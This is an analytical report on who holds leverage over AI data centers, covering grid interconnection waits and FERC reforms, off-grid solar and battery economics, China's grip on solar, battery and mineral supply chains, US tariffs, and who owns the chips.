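The utility and grid operator can withhold permission and influence who pays for a new substation or line, and their rules determine whose request they study first. Howland (2026), in *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements*, describes two disputes over terms that reached FERC. Microsoft says agreements for data centers in Wisconsin fail to protect other customers, and the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accuses the Illinois utility ComEd of using its monopoly to stop a project.

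Grid operators can cut power in an emergency, and this takes effect as fast as closing a gas pipeline. But they do it to prevent wider blackouts, and federal law forbids undue discrimination between customers, so they can't easily use it to threaten one AI company. They get their leverage mainly from delay, often without wanting it.

### How long developers wait

Fortune (2026) puts the average wait for grid power at four years. Camus, Princeton and encoord's *Flexible Data Centers* (2025), which Google paid for and reviewed before publication, gives a range of three to seven years in the United States. Building the data center takes only 18 to 24 months. Critchley's *Recent AI data centre BESS technology and deployment partnerships* (2026) reports that the wait can reach ten years in some parts of the world, and that Britain is starting to give data centers priority rather than connecting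 customers strictly in the order they applied.

| Estimate | Wait for the grid | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | 2.5 years | American data centers that already have permits |
| Newkirk and colleagues | 2.5 to 5 years | American states, based on the waits of power plants |
| Fortune | 4 years | Average for data centers |
| Camus, Princeton and encoord | 3 to 7 years | American data centers |
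| Critchley | Up to 10 years | The slowest places worldwide |

The estimate by Newkirk and colleagues is the only one here that compares states, but it relies on the queue of power plants applying to send electricity into the network, rather than data centers applying to take it out. A region's lines may be unable to carry away the output of another solar farm but easily able to serve a new factory, or the reverse. So the ranking of states could be wrong, though the national range is plausible.

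A faster queue for power plants helps data centers only indirectly, by giving the region more electricity to sell, because it doesn't move them up their own queue. In June 2026 FERC approved a fast track at PJM for up to ten power projects a year over two years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Each project must have at least 250 MW of capacity and be able to start within three years. Twenty projects of the minimum size would add 5 GW.

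Developers who leave the grid queue still have to wait for equipment. Newkirk and colleagues report waits of four to seven years for new gas turbines, which is as long as many grid waits, although smaller turbines and engines can be running in 18 to 24 months. *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke based partly on industry interviews, cites a warning from the data center consultant Whitney Switzer that off-grid developers could also struggle to obtain transformers or hire skilled technicians.

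The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects gas turbine backlogs and unstable fuel prices to strengthen the case for battery storage in North America. Its analysis, reported in *4-hour storage cheaper than gas peakers across global markets* (Walton, 2026), compared four-hour batteries with peakers, gas plants that run only when demand is highest.

### A faster connection, with conditions

Regulators and utilities increasingly offer what Latitude Media calls a "speed to power bargain." A data center connects to the grid sooner if it brings its own generation or lets the grid operator reduce its supply when the grid is short of capacity.

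In December 2025 FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to write clearer rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant. These data centers would be able to buy non-firm service, which doesn't guarantee them power when the network is strained, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers*. FERC also found that PJM didn't fully count customers with on-site generation when it planned how much capacity the region needed. A data center with its own plant may suddenly need the grid when that plant fails, so the grid operator still has to plan for it unless the site disconnects completely.

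PJM's board approved a plan under which new data centers would either bring new generation or accept early power cuts. FERC rejected most of it on October 9, 2026, finding that cutting off users who lacked matching generation intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM could technically interrupt these customers but lacked the legal authority to impose the plan in that form.

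FERC had already started a broader reform. On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to defend or rewrite their rules for large users. It asked them to address five matters:

- faster studies of connection requests
- protection for other customers from the cost of upgrades
- rules for on-site generation
- new services for users that can reduce their demand
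- joint studies of large users and the power plants that will serve them

One of the six, the Southwest Power Pool, already had such rules, which FERC had accepted in January, according to Climate Solutions Law.

The operators had until August 17 to respond, or they could ask for a pause of up to 90 days to prepare reforms (Orrick, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*, 2026). Major operators filed proposals on November 16. PJM's would combine requests from large users and power plants in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). Other proposals focus on flexible demand, users that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. If FERC approves PJM's plan, developers would get an answer sooner, but the utility would still have to build any upgrades.

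It is still unclear who will pay for network upgrades. Consumer advocates from five states complained that FERC's order to PJM didn't address how to divide the cost (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). If other customers pay, they have a reason to oppose new data centers, and their opposition could slow connections again.

The law firm Linklaters points out that FERC's June orders don't apply to utilities outside the six regions, which leaves out most of Arizona, Nevada and New Mexico. The reforms could therefore shorten waits in Ohio and Virginia but not in the sunniest states, which would weaken one reason to build in the desert.

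Texas Senate Bill 6, which took effect in June 2025, requires new users of 75 MW or more to help pay for their connections and to tell ERCOT about backup generation that could meet at least half their demand. During a grid emergency ERCOT can order them to use that backup or reduce their demand. A data center with large batteries could obey such an order without stopping its computers, at least for a few hours.

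Texas regulators also replaced one-by-one studies with batch studies, so that ERCOT can divide the available capacity among many applicants at once. The first, "Batch Zero," was due to begin in summer 2026, and Linklaters expects applications for the next to open in summer 2027. A developer that misses a batch could wait a year before its study begins. Maura Yates, who runs the electricity company Mothership Energy, told Troutman Pepper Locke that this kind of uncertainty was pushing developers toward other sources of power.

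### Leaving the grid for good

A completely off-grid site needs no permission to connect, pays for no network upgrades and can't be cut off in a grid emergency. But steady power from solar panels in West Texas would probably cost it $175 to $270 per megawatt-hour. It would also need far more land, so it would need land approvals in place of grid approvals.

The investor Peter Perri III told Troutman Pepper Locke that a 1 GW gas plant fits on about 40 acres, while 1 GW of solar panels needs about 5,000. This understates the land solar needs, because supplying a constant 1 GW takes roughly 6 GW of panels. But Perri's claim that cost-effective batteries supply power for only about an hour is too pessimistic, since Al Dhafra's batteries could supply its full 1 GW for 19 hours.

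Off-grid sites also lose the grid as a backup. Perri reports that data center operators want power 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A single power plant can't provide that, and an off-grid solar site designed for 99% reliability could be short of power for 88 hours a year. Many AI companies could probably accept this, since Newkirk and colleagues found that even 99.9% reliability was not worth its cost on solar power. But a cloud company that has promised its customers near-perfect service would need generators as well.

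Being unable to sell surplus power matters less. Ember's 1 GW design for Las Vegas produces about 5.5 GWh a day more than the data center uses, including what the batteries waste. If the owner could sell all of it at $20 per megawatt-hour, the income would be

$$5{,}500\ \text{MWh} \times 365 \times \$20 \approx \$40\ \text{million a year}$$

That is less than 5% of the site's electricity cost. The greater risk is that the AI company leaves, because a solar plant with no grid connection has no other buyer. Lenders are likely to charge more for that risk.

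### Running on-site until the grid arrives

Many developers want on-site power only for the first few years. Haynes Strader of Skybox Datacenters, which builds campuses of up to 600 MW in Texas, prefers grid power but told Troutman Pepper Locke that newer projects would start on their own supply, with the hope of connecting to the grid later. Strader expects that supply to be natural gas.

A bridge of this kind weakens the utility's leverage because waiting costs the developer less. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs a 100 MW site $543 million. Suppose the site could run on solar power at $175 to $270 per megawatt-hour while it waited, instead of paying $75 for grid power. If it used 100 MW constantly, the extra cost of another year without the grid would be

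$$876{,}000\ \text{MWh} \times (\$100\ \text{to}\ \$195) \approx \$88\ \text{to}\ \$171\ \text{million}$$

The cost of delay would fall by about 70 to 85%, so the developer could hold out for better terms. But these solar prices are based on the owner using the panels for decades, including after the site connects to the grid.

So far, batteries at data centers have mostly supported gas generation by absorbing sudden changes in demand. Fortune cites a BloombergNEF projection that 9.8 GWh of storage will support gas generation at data centers through 2030. At Ember's Las Vegas ratio, the same batteries would keep less than 0.6 GW of solar-powered computing running overnight. The projection implies that developers will use batteries to make gas plants steadier, with little effect on how much gas the plants burn.

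### Accepting interruptions to connect sooner

Power grids have spare capacity for most of the year because utilities build them for the few hours of highest demand. A data center that stops drawing power in those hours may not need to wait for new lines and power plants. In remarks to Energywire reproduced by the Nicholas Institute, Tyler Norris of Duke University called trading this flexibility for a faster connection "the holy grail for hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies).

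A Duke study from 2025 estimated that the existing American grid could take nearly 100 GW of large new users with minimal impact, according to the American Public Power Association. Reinhardt expects AI data centers to need that much new power by 2030. The spare capacity will not always be where developers want it, and factories and electric vehicles will use some of it.

Camus, Princeton and encoord tested the idea at specific sites. In their plan, a data center accepts a flexible connection and also brings its own capacity, such as batteries, generators or computing jobs that it can pause. The American Public Power Association gives these results for a 500 MW site:

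| | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to full operation | About two years, or three to five years sooner than usual |
| Hours with grid power available | More than 99% |
| Use of on-site resources | 40 to 70 hours a year |
| Cuts caused by limits on transmission lines | 7 to 35 hours a year |

A site that must stop using the grid entirely for several hours needs batteries or generators. Pausing jobs would not be enough at most sites if Li's estimate of a 6% cut for Alibaba's fleet is typical. Smaller cuts can still help other customers. A 2026 Duke study found that reducing data centers' peak demand by 1 to 2% could lower electricity rates by 0.5 to 2.8%, according to Construction Dive.

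Batteries for this purpose are cheap by AI standards. A 500 MW site would need 2 GWh to run for four hours, which would cost $300 million at around $150 per kilowatt-hour, roughly Ember's installed price adjusted for American equipment costs. The Carnegie estimate for the cost of a one-year delay, scaled up to 500 MW, is $2.7 billion, nine times as much. An off-grid solar site of the same size would need 8.5 GWh of batteries and, at Perri's 5,000 acres per gigawatt, about 15,000 acres of panels. Longer interruptions would require generators or a pause in computing, but even shutting down for all 70 hours would cost about $48 million a year at an ordinary chip rent of $12 million per megawatt.

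Aligned Data Centers expects a battery to let a site in Oregon open years earlier, according to Inside Climate News' *How Batteries Could Play a Role in Data Center Rollouts*. Google has signed two utility agreements that rely on shifting its electricity demand.

Grid operators' rules can still obstruct batteries built next to data centers. In *Unlocking Storage Is the Solution to Data Center Strain*, the environmental group NRDC criticizes PJM's "deliverability" requirement, under which a new power source should be able to support reliability anywhere on the system. A battery next to a data center might solve a local shortage long before the network can carry its power elsewhere. NRDC wants PJM to relax the requirement for such batteries.

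### The Georgetown and Duke study

In *The Storage Solution*, a study from Georgetown and Duke universities, Burnand and Hitchcock (2026) make a broader case for batteries on the public grid. They cite an estimate that data centers could make American power plants' emissions up to 28% higher in 2030 than they would otherwise be. They argue that batteries can add capacity quickly without expensive new power plants or transmission lines. Batteries can also store renewable power for later and replace polluting backup generators.

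MATR's *Why batteries, not gas plants, should be data centers' first choice* (2026) recommends different policies depending on how a state organizes its electricity industry. Where one utility owns both the power plants and the wires, the paper suggests "Bring Your Own New Clean Energy" tariffs, which are special terms for large customers that add clean supply. Where separate companies own them, the state could set storage targets and buy batteries in stages as new data centers connect. The paper reports that Nevada, Minnesota, Illinois, Maryland and New Jersey have begun to explore policies that favor storage.

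MATR also reports that American utilities plan more than 60 GW of new gas plants, on top of the on-site plants that data center developers propose. Burnand and Hitchcock call huge gas-powered sites "a design choice, not an inevitability" in *The Storage Solution*, the Georgetown Climate Center's summary of their study. They are right about plants that would run only at peak times, which batteries can often replace. But batteries don't generate electricity, so a region that lacks enough power for days at a time needs more solar farms, gas plants or other sources to charge them.

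### What grid operators would keep

On-site power as a bridge has the best record so far because developers are already using it, mostly with gas. Flexible connection has the strongest economic case because it needs about a quarter of the batteries of an off-grid solar site and keeps the grid available in more than 99% of hours. But most of the evidence for it comes from simulations, and FERC's rejection of PJM's plan shows that the legal terms may take longer to settle than the engineering. Leaving the grid entirely for solar power has the weakest support, except for companies in sunny places that can get neither gas nor a grid connection for years.

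If flexible connections become common, grid operators will lose some of the leverage they get from making customers wait, but gain a more routine right to interrupt power to their largest customers. A battery that covers a few peak hours works almost as well in Ohio as in Arizona. Cheap batteries could therefore make it easier for AI companies to stay near existing grids, even though the falling price of solar panels gives them a reason to consider building in the desert.

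## Whether panel, battery and mineral suppliers gain leverage

A developer who buys batteries to connect to the grid sooner, or solar panels to run without it, will probably buy equipment that comes from China or contains Chinese parts. Higher prices would hardly matter to an AI company, but if China refused to sell batteries, it could delay a site for months, and few other countries could supply replacements quickly.

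### From the mine to the finished product

A solar panel begins as polysilicon, an extremely pure form of silicon. Factories melt it into ingots, slice the ingots into thin wafers, and turn the wafers into cells that produce current. They print fine silver lines on the cells to collect the current, then assemble them into panels, or modules. A storage battery needs lithium and graphite, which refiners purify before other factories make them into the battery's two electrodes. Panels and batteries both need copper, mainly for wiring.

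The table shows China's share of each step. The solar figures come from S&P Global, the IEA's *Supply chain risks and industrial competitiveness* and IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications* (2025). The others come from the Bank of Finland research institute's review *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (BOFIT, 2026) and two IEA publications, including *Global battery markets are growing strongly* (2026).

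| Step | China's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 95% | Capacity, 2025 |
| Solar wafers | 95% | Capacity, 2024 |
| Solar supply chain overall, including cells | about 85% | Capacity, 2024 |
| Finished solar panels | 86% | Output, 2024 |
| Refined copper | 47% | 2025 |
| Refined lithium | 74% | 2025 |
| Battery-grade graphite | 94% | 2025 |
| Anode materials, mostly graphite | 97% | Capacity, 2024 |
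| Lithium-ion batteries of all kinds | well over 80% | Output, 2025 |
| Lithium iron phosphate batteries | almost all | Capacity, 2025 |

The last row matters most for a solar-powered data center, because more than 90% of storage projects use lithium iron phosphate batteries.

Panels are easier to replace than wafers. The IEA tested what would happen if each clean energy supply chain lost its largest exporter. In most chains, factories outside China could in theory have met most of the 2024 demand outside China at the final stage. But every chain had at least one earlier step where those factories could have met less than a quarter of that demand.

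The world's wafer factories could make about 1,230 GW a year by the end of 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*. If 5% of that capacity is outside China, those factories could supply wafers for around 60 GW of panels a year, enough for ten 1 GW solar-powered data centers if nobody else bought any.

Silver is a concern for the solar industry as a whole, since the panels shipped in 2025 contained 7,244 tons of it, about 21% of the world's supply. A single 1 GW site would need only about 60 tons.

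### China's efforts to raise solar prices

Chinese solar companies have been selling too cheaply to make money. Module prices fell by half in 2023 and another 25% in 2024, according to CSIS's *China’s Solar Industry Is in Upheaval*, and the industry's attempts to restrain itself did little to stop the price war.

On April 1, 2026, the Chinese government stopped refunding value-added tax on exported wafers, cells and modules. It is also introducing stricter energy limits and a standard method of calculating production costs to help regulators identify companies that sell below cost, according to Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026).

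Export prices have recovered somewhat. In the first nine months of 2026, China's module exports fell 12% by volume but rose 7.8% by value, as reported by 胥 (2026), in *前三季出货量降12%、金额增7.8%，光伏组件出海低价抢单模式遇拐点？*. The average price therefore rose by

$$\frac{1.078}{0.877} - 1 \approx 23\%$$

or from about 8.8 to 10.9 cents per watt. An official of a Chinese exporters' association told 胥 that the end of the tax refund was one cause and the campaign against price cutting another. Demand from countries worried about oil and gas prices also helped.

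These policies seem aimed more at rescuing unprofitable factories than at pressuring foreign buyers. The price increase adds only about $120 million to the cost of the 6 GW of panels in Ember's design for a 1 GW site. The consultancy InfoLink expects weak demand in China to limit further increases in late 2026 (Bhambhani, 2026, *China's Solar Module Exports Rebound 45% In September 2026*).

### Controls on the means of making panels

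A proposal that China published on October 16, 2026, could have a longer-lasting effect. It would add 40 technologies to a list of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. Twelve concern solar manufacturing, 23 AI and five biomedicine, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The outright bans in the proposed controls would apply to selected methods for making polysilicon, very thin wafers and newer types of cell, according to *Beyond Solar Panels* (2026). The controls would not cover finished panels, so a foreign developer could still buy Chinese panels, but a foreign manufacturer might struggle to build a factory that could compete with Chinese ones.

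The draft also covers some machines that contain these technologies, such as furnaces for growing silicon crystals and tools for slicing wafers. It applies only to machines above certain size or speed thresholds, as Shanghai Metals Market's *US Extends Tariff Exclusions, China Eyes Export Curbs* explains, so manufacturers could still import less advanced ones. The public comment period closed on November 15, but a temporary requirement to register exports took effect the day the draft was published.

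China calls the revision routine and says it does not target any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). It could still slow rivals. India Ratings and Research expects delays or higher costs for Indian companies that are starting to build ingot and wafer factories, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 12 Solar Manufacturing Technologies* (2026).

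### Which mineral and battery controls apply now

China has suspended its broadest controls on battery technology and rare earths until January 2027. The table shows the controls' status in early December 2026.

| Controls | What they cover | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Seven heavy rare earth elements | In force |
| October 2025 | More rare earths, some foreign products containing them, battery materials, and battery-making equipment and technology | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
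| 2024, for all American buyers | A near-total ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for civilian and military use, and stricter checks on graphite | Suspended until January 27, 2027 |
| 2024, for American military users | All goods with both civilian and military uses | In force |

Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) points out that the October 2025 package covers specified products and technologies, not every battery. If China enforced the package, developers might still be able to buy finished storage batteries from China, but battery factories elsewhere might run short of materials and machines.

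China's April 2025 rare earth controls are the best recent evidence that it can use its supplies as leverage. They forced some carmakers to cut output or briefly stop production, according to the IEA. China expanded the controls that October, then suspended the expansion as part of a wider deal after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

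Both governments made concessions, so it is hard to say how much the controls achieved on their own. The controls also affected carmakers rather than AI companies. But the threat remains because the extensions are short, and in November the American trade representative was still pressing China to meet its rare earth commitments.

### American barriers

American trade policy currently adds more to the price of panels than Chinese policy does. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (2026) uses Section 232, a law that lets the president restrict imports for national security reasons. Since December 4, 2026, the minimum price has been 38 cents per watt for imported modules and 22 cents for cells. A 15% tariff also applies to most of them, whichever country they come from.

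An importer with the right documents pays the difference between the invoice price and the minimum. For a module invoiced at 25 cents, an example in Joule Post's *US Solar Module Price Floor Hits US$0.38 per Watt* (2026), the total would be about

$$\$0.25 + \$0.13 + 0.15 \times \$0.25 \approx \$0.42$$

per watt. Without the documents, the importer owes the full 38 cents on top of the invoice price, plus the tariff. The consultancy Intertek CEA finds that new American orders already cost at least 40 cents per watt, more than four times the average world price of 9 cents in 2025.

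For a site with 6 GW of panels, the extra 17 cents per watt comes to $1 billion. Spread over 25 years at 7% interest, that adds about $10 per megawatt-hour to the cost of steady solar power.

The price floor also protects American buyers from foreign price increases, though expensively. If a supplier raised its price from 20 to 30 cents per watt, the minimum-price duty would fall from 18 cents to 8, and the buyer would pay at most 1.5 cents more. Most of the supplier's gain would come out of American tariff revenue.

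Other measures make it hard to avoid the problem by importing cells and assembling panels in the United States. Shanghai Metals Market reports that Chinese cells and wafers face an additional 50% tariff under Section 301, which covers unfair trade practices. In October, the US International Trade Commission completed the injury findings needed for duties on cells and modules from India, Indonesia and Laos.

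American factories can assemble 75.3 GW of modules a year but make only 10.6 GW of cells, according to industry figures cited by Shanghai Metals Market. A year's output of cells would supply fewer than two solar-powered data centers of 1 GW each. Another 19.1 GW of annual cell capacity is under construction, which would raise the number of data centers to about five.

The new factories need machines that come largely from China. The United States has exempted 14 types of solar manufacturing equipment from a 25% tariff, but only until January 9, 2027. The latest extension lasts only two months, compared with 17 for the first exemption. China proposes to control exports of many of the same types of equipment. American cell makers could therefore face both a higher US tariff and a Chinese export restriction on the same machines, such as furnaces.

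Companies that promise to build American polysilicon, ingot, wafer or cell factories can apply to import some equipment and materials free of the Section 232 duties if they start construction by January 20, 2029. The exemption may help a manufacturer in the 2030s, but it does little for an AI company that wants power in two years.

The tax law of July 2025 denies federal credits to new solar and battery projects that get too much of their equipment from suppliers with close ties to China. A developer may have to choose between the credit and the cheapest batteries.

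All this gives developers a reason to build solar-powered AI sites abroad. Panels for a 1 GW site cost about $1.9 billion more at American prices than at world prices. But a war-risk premium of 1% a year on a $30 billion site in the Gulf would use up that saving in a little over six years.

### What one site would be exposed to

The 6 GW of panels in Ember's design equal 0.85% of the 706 GW that manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2025.

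The share of world battery output is harder to calculate. The IEA values the 2025 battery market at more than $150 billion, and BloombergNEF's average price that year was about $111 per kilowatt-hour. These figures imply at least 1,350 GWh of batteries. One site's 17 GWh would be up to 1.3% of that year's supply, and roughly 8% of the batteries that went into storage projects.

The next table shows what would happen if panel and battery prices both doubled. The world column uses 9 cents per watt for panels and BloombergNEF's $89 per kilowatt-hour for storage batteries. The American column uses 40 cents and $100.

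| | World prices | American prices |
|---|---|---|
| 6 GW of panels | $0.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 17 GWh of batteries | $1.5 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Extra cost if both prices doubled | $2.1 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Extra cost compared with $44 billion of servers | 5% | 9% |

Even the larger increase is unlikely to stop a company that can afford the servers. A supplier that only raised its prices would earn more but gain little influence over where the company builds or whom it serves.

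Suppliers could do more damage by refusing to deliver than by raising prices. If the Carnegie estimates scale with size, a three-month delay would cost a 1 GW site about $1.8 billion, and a one-year delay $5.4 billion. At world prices, a three- to four-month cutoff would cost about as much as doubling prices. A developer who could switch to gas or the grid would lose less, so the threat is strongest in countries with little of either.

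Exposure to suppliers grows quickly with the number of sites. Using solar power for all the growth that Reinhardt expects by 2030 would take about a fifth of the world's 2025 panel shipments and almost a third of its battery output each year for four years. Batteries are therefore the more serious constraint, and China dominates their production more completely than it does that of panels.

### Miners, refiners and machine makers

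Some mining countries have already restricted exports. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines two-thirds of the world's cobalt, limited its exports, helping push up the price by around 130%. But lithium iron phosphate batteries contain no cobalt, so the shortage hardly affects a solar-powered data center that uses them. Zimbabwe has restricted trade in lithium and Mozambique in graphite, but neither country dominates world supply.

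High mineral prices would have little effect either. The IEA calculates that tripling battery material prices would raise the final price of a storage system by around 5%. At Ember's installed price of $125 per kilowatt-hour, that increase is about $100 million for a 1 GW site.

Refiners are in a stronger position than miners because many mines depend on them. China's strength is in processing. It mines only 2 to 8% of the world's copper, cobalt and nickel, though its companies own many mines abroad. New refineries outside China cost 20% to over 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. BOFIT reports an IEA forecast that China's share of natural graphite mining will fall from 80% to about 53% by 2035, while its share of battery-grade processing will stay above 90%. New mines alone would not make battery makers less dependent on Chinese refineries.

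Only a handful of companies outside China make key machines for processing battery-grade graphite. A country that wanted its own graphite supply to avoid relying on China might therefore have to buy the machines from China.

Panel and battery makers could not easily organize a cutoff by themselves. In most clean energy technologies, the largest company has only 5 to 20% of the world's capacity, and Chinese manufacturers have competed so fiercely that some sold below cost. Only the Chinese government could make enough of them stop selling at once. Restricting finished storage batteries and battery-grade graphite would have the greatest effect, while restricting manufacturing equipment would work more slowly, by preventing rivals from catching up.

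### Why a cutoff might fail

A general embargo would be very expensive for China, which exported over $165 billion of clean energy equipment in 2025. It would also leave even more factories idle, because world manufacturing capacity in 2024 was already more than twice demand for solar equipment and more than three times demand for battery cells, according to the IEA's *The market value of key energy technologies reached record levels in 2025*.

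But most of the spare factories are in China, so they give Chinese companies a reason to sell without giving buyers a supplier outside China. The same is probably true of the 400,000 tons of polysilicon that producers and traders held at the end of 2024. At around 1.8 grams per watt, that could make about 220 GW of panels, nearly a third of a year's shipments, but it would do little for foreign factories if it stayed in China.

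A ban on sales to the United States alone would cost China much less, at least for panels. North and South America together received only 12% of its panel exports in September 2026. Such a ban would also be easier to evade. Kenya imported 3.45 GW of Chinese solar cells that month, and InfoLink expects factories there to assemble many of them into panels, mainly for the American market. But Bhambhani adds that Kenya's factories may not yet be able to handle so many cells.

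Battery buyers have some alternatives too. According to the IEA, companies including LG Energy Solution and Ford switched more than 50 GWh of American battery production capacity to lithium iron phosphate in 2025, largely for storage. That could equip about three 1 GW sites a year. AI companies could also outbid carmakers for nickel-based batteries from South Korea or Japan. These cost at least two-thirds more than lithium iron phosphate batteries, which would add about $1 billion to the cost of a 1 GW site.

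These alternatives would help less if China also withheld materials. Almost no storage system in use outside China could be built without Chinese batteries or components, according to Batteries International. Chinese companies also own about 5% of battery manufacturing capacity outside China, and the IEA expects their share to reach a quarter by 2030.

Stockpiles could cover part of the gap. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials for less than $900 million a year in total. A graphite reserve would keep existing battery factories running but would not replace finished batteries in a country with few factories. American tariff policy has discouraged companies from storing solar equipment. The August proclamation told the Commerce Department to restrict imports by any company that stockpiled before the new duties began.

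Rival factories will take time to reduce existing suppliers' leverage. The IEA expects no major improvement in the security of clean energy supply chains before the end of the decade. The number of planned factories has also fallen since 2024, because low prices make it hard for new manufacturers to profit. Overcapacity makes a supply cutoff less likely in the short term, but it prolongs the dependence that would make a cutoff harmful.

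### Gas plants and data centers need these minerals too

A company that chooses gas over solar still depends on Chinese suppliers. Gas turbine blades have heat-resistant coatings that contain yttrium, one of the seven rare earth elements China put under export controls in April 2025. Turbine alloys can also contain cobalt and tungsten. The IEA ranks all three among the materials most exposed to supply disruptions, and the price of tungsten rose sixfold as China tightened its controls and demand grew.

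Data centers use other controlled materials regardless of where their electricity comes from. Some power converters contain gallium, and fiber-optic cables contain germanium. Gallium costs about five times as much in Europe as in China. Copper makes up 10 to 15% of the price of transformers and power cables. The IEA projects that in 2035 mines and recyclers will supply a quarter less copper than the world needs.

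Companies could stockpile the small amounts of yttrium, gallium and germanium they need more easily than 17 GWh of batteries. The controls China was enforcing in December 2026 affected gas turbines more directly than solar panels, which contain no yttrium. The controls it had suspended would, if reinstated, mainly threaten the factories that other countries are building to reduce their dependence on Chinese batteries.

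## Whether control follows chips and ownership instead of energy

A data center needs advanced chips whether it runs on gas, sunlight or the grid. Only a few companies design these chips, and five American companies own most of the ones sold so far. Some analysts therefore think energy has little to do with control. In their view, a country with cheap power can attract data centers, but the chips' owners decide who uses them, and the United States decides who can buy more chips.

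### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google has the largest share, about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to 5 million H100 chips. Nearly 4 million of those come from Google's own chips, called TPUs, so Google depends much less on Nvidia than its rivals do. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners.

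Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns ownership informally. Outside investors partly own some data centers that it credits to technology companies, and others are collateral for loans.

The companies that build the most capable models often rent their chips. The table combines these ownership records with estimates of use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| AI developer | Computing used in December 2025, in H100-equivalents | Main owners of the chips |
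|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing hardware they use. The hardware's owners could refuse to renew a contract or give their own AI divisions priority. Both developers limit this risk by renting from several companies, but they might struggle to replace a large supplier during a shortage.

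### Four layers of control

Several parties can share control of one site. In Johor, Malaysia, Speedmatrix reportedly operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Malaysia, the United States and at least three companies each had some say over those chips.

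| Party | What it can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| State where the building stands | Inspect, tax, close or seize the site | It usually can't supply new chips |
| Owner of the chips | Choose customers and end contracts | It must obey the host state and its own government |
| Company running the service | Decide which models run and who may use them | It needs the owner's chips, unless it has its own |
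| State that licenses chip exports | Refuse new chips or attach conditions to them | It can't easily stop chips already running abroad |

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, similarly divide the question into how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. They studied nine large cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe. The companies had 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centers), of which 132, in 33 countries, had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centers run by their own cloud companies. Most of the chips came from Nvidia.

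The census leaves out smaller local providers, and it counts regions without measuring their size. The United States has 26 of the 132 regions, or 20%, but about 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022.

Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips in these companies' clouds, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) calls countries with none "Compute Deserts." Cheap solar power could help some of them host their first AI data centers. It would not change who owned the data centers or supplied the chips unless local companies could also afford to buy them.

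Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far American law might reach through the companies that operate data centers. They recorded 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the investment value, because they ran many of the largest. Another research group had estimated that 54% of the world's capacity stood inside the United States, so the total within reach of American law was about

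$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 76\%$$

The American share of the value of projects with AI uses was 56%. If that share holds outside China, and American companies run nothing inside China, the total for AI would be about 82% (0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56), based on Epoch AI's newer location figures.

These estimates are rough because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024 and could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment value. They also measured where the United States could claim authority, which a host state might contest. Still, they confirmed domestic operators for only 11% of the value, so building a data center at home often leaves a foreign government with some legal authority over it.

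### What the host can do

A host state can still stop a company that owns plenty of chips. Google owns more AI computing than any other company. Yet in November 2026 Belgium halted work on Google's nearly finished data center in Farciennes after the project lost its amended permit, according to *Belgium halts Google's data center as permits reshape AI* (Linford, 2026). About 12% of the projects that Richardson and colleagues recorded had run into serious trouble, most often because of politics or regulation in the host country or a shortage of money, energy, skilled staff or chips.

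Host states have the most choice before anyone builds a data center. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, examined where three American and three Chinese cloud companies had data centers in October 2023. Countries that imported more from the United States or China hosted more data centers run by that power's companies. Countries with a history of conflict with either power were much less likely to host its companies, even after allowing for the effect of conflict on trade. The researchers conclude that governments outside the two powers make real choices about whom to depend on. But nearly all of them were choosing between American and Chinese companies, and few had a domestic alternative of the same size.

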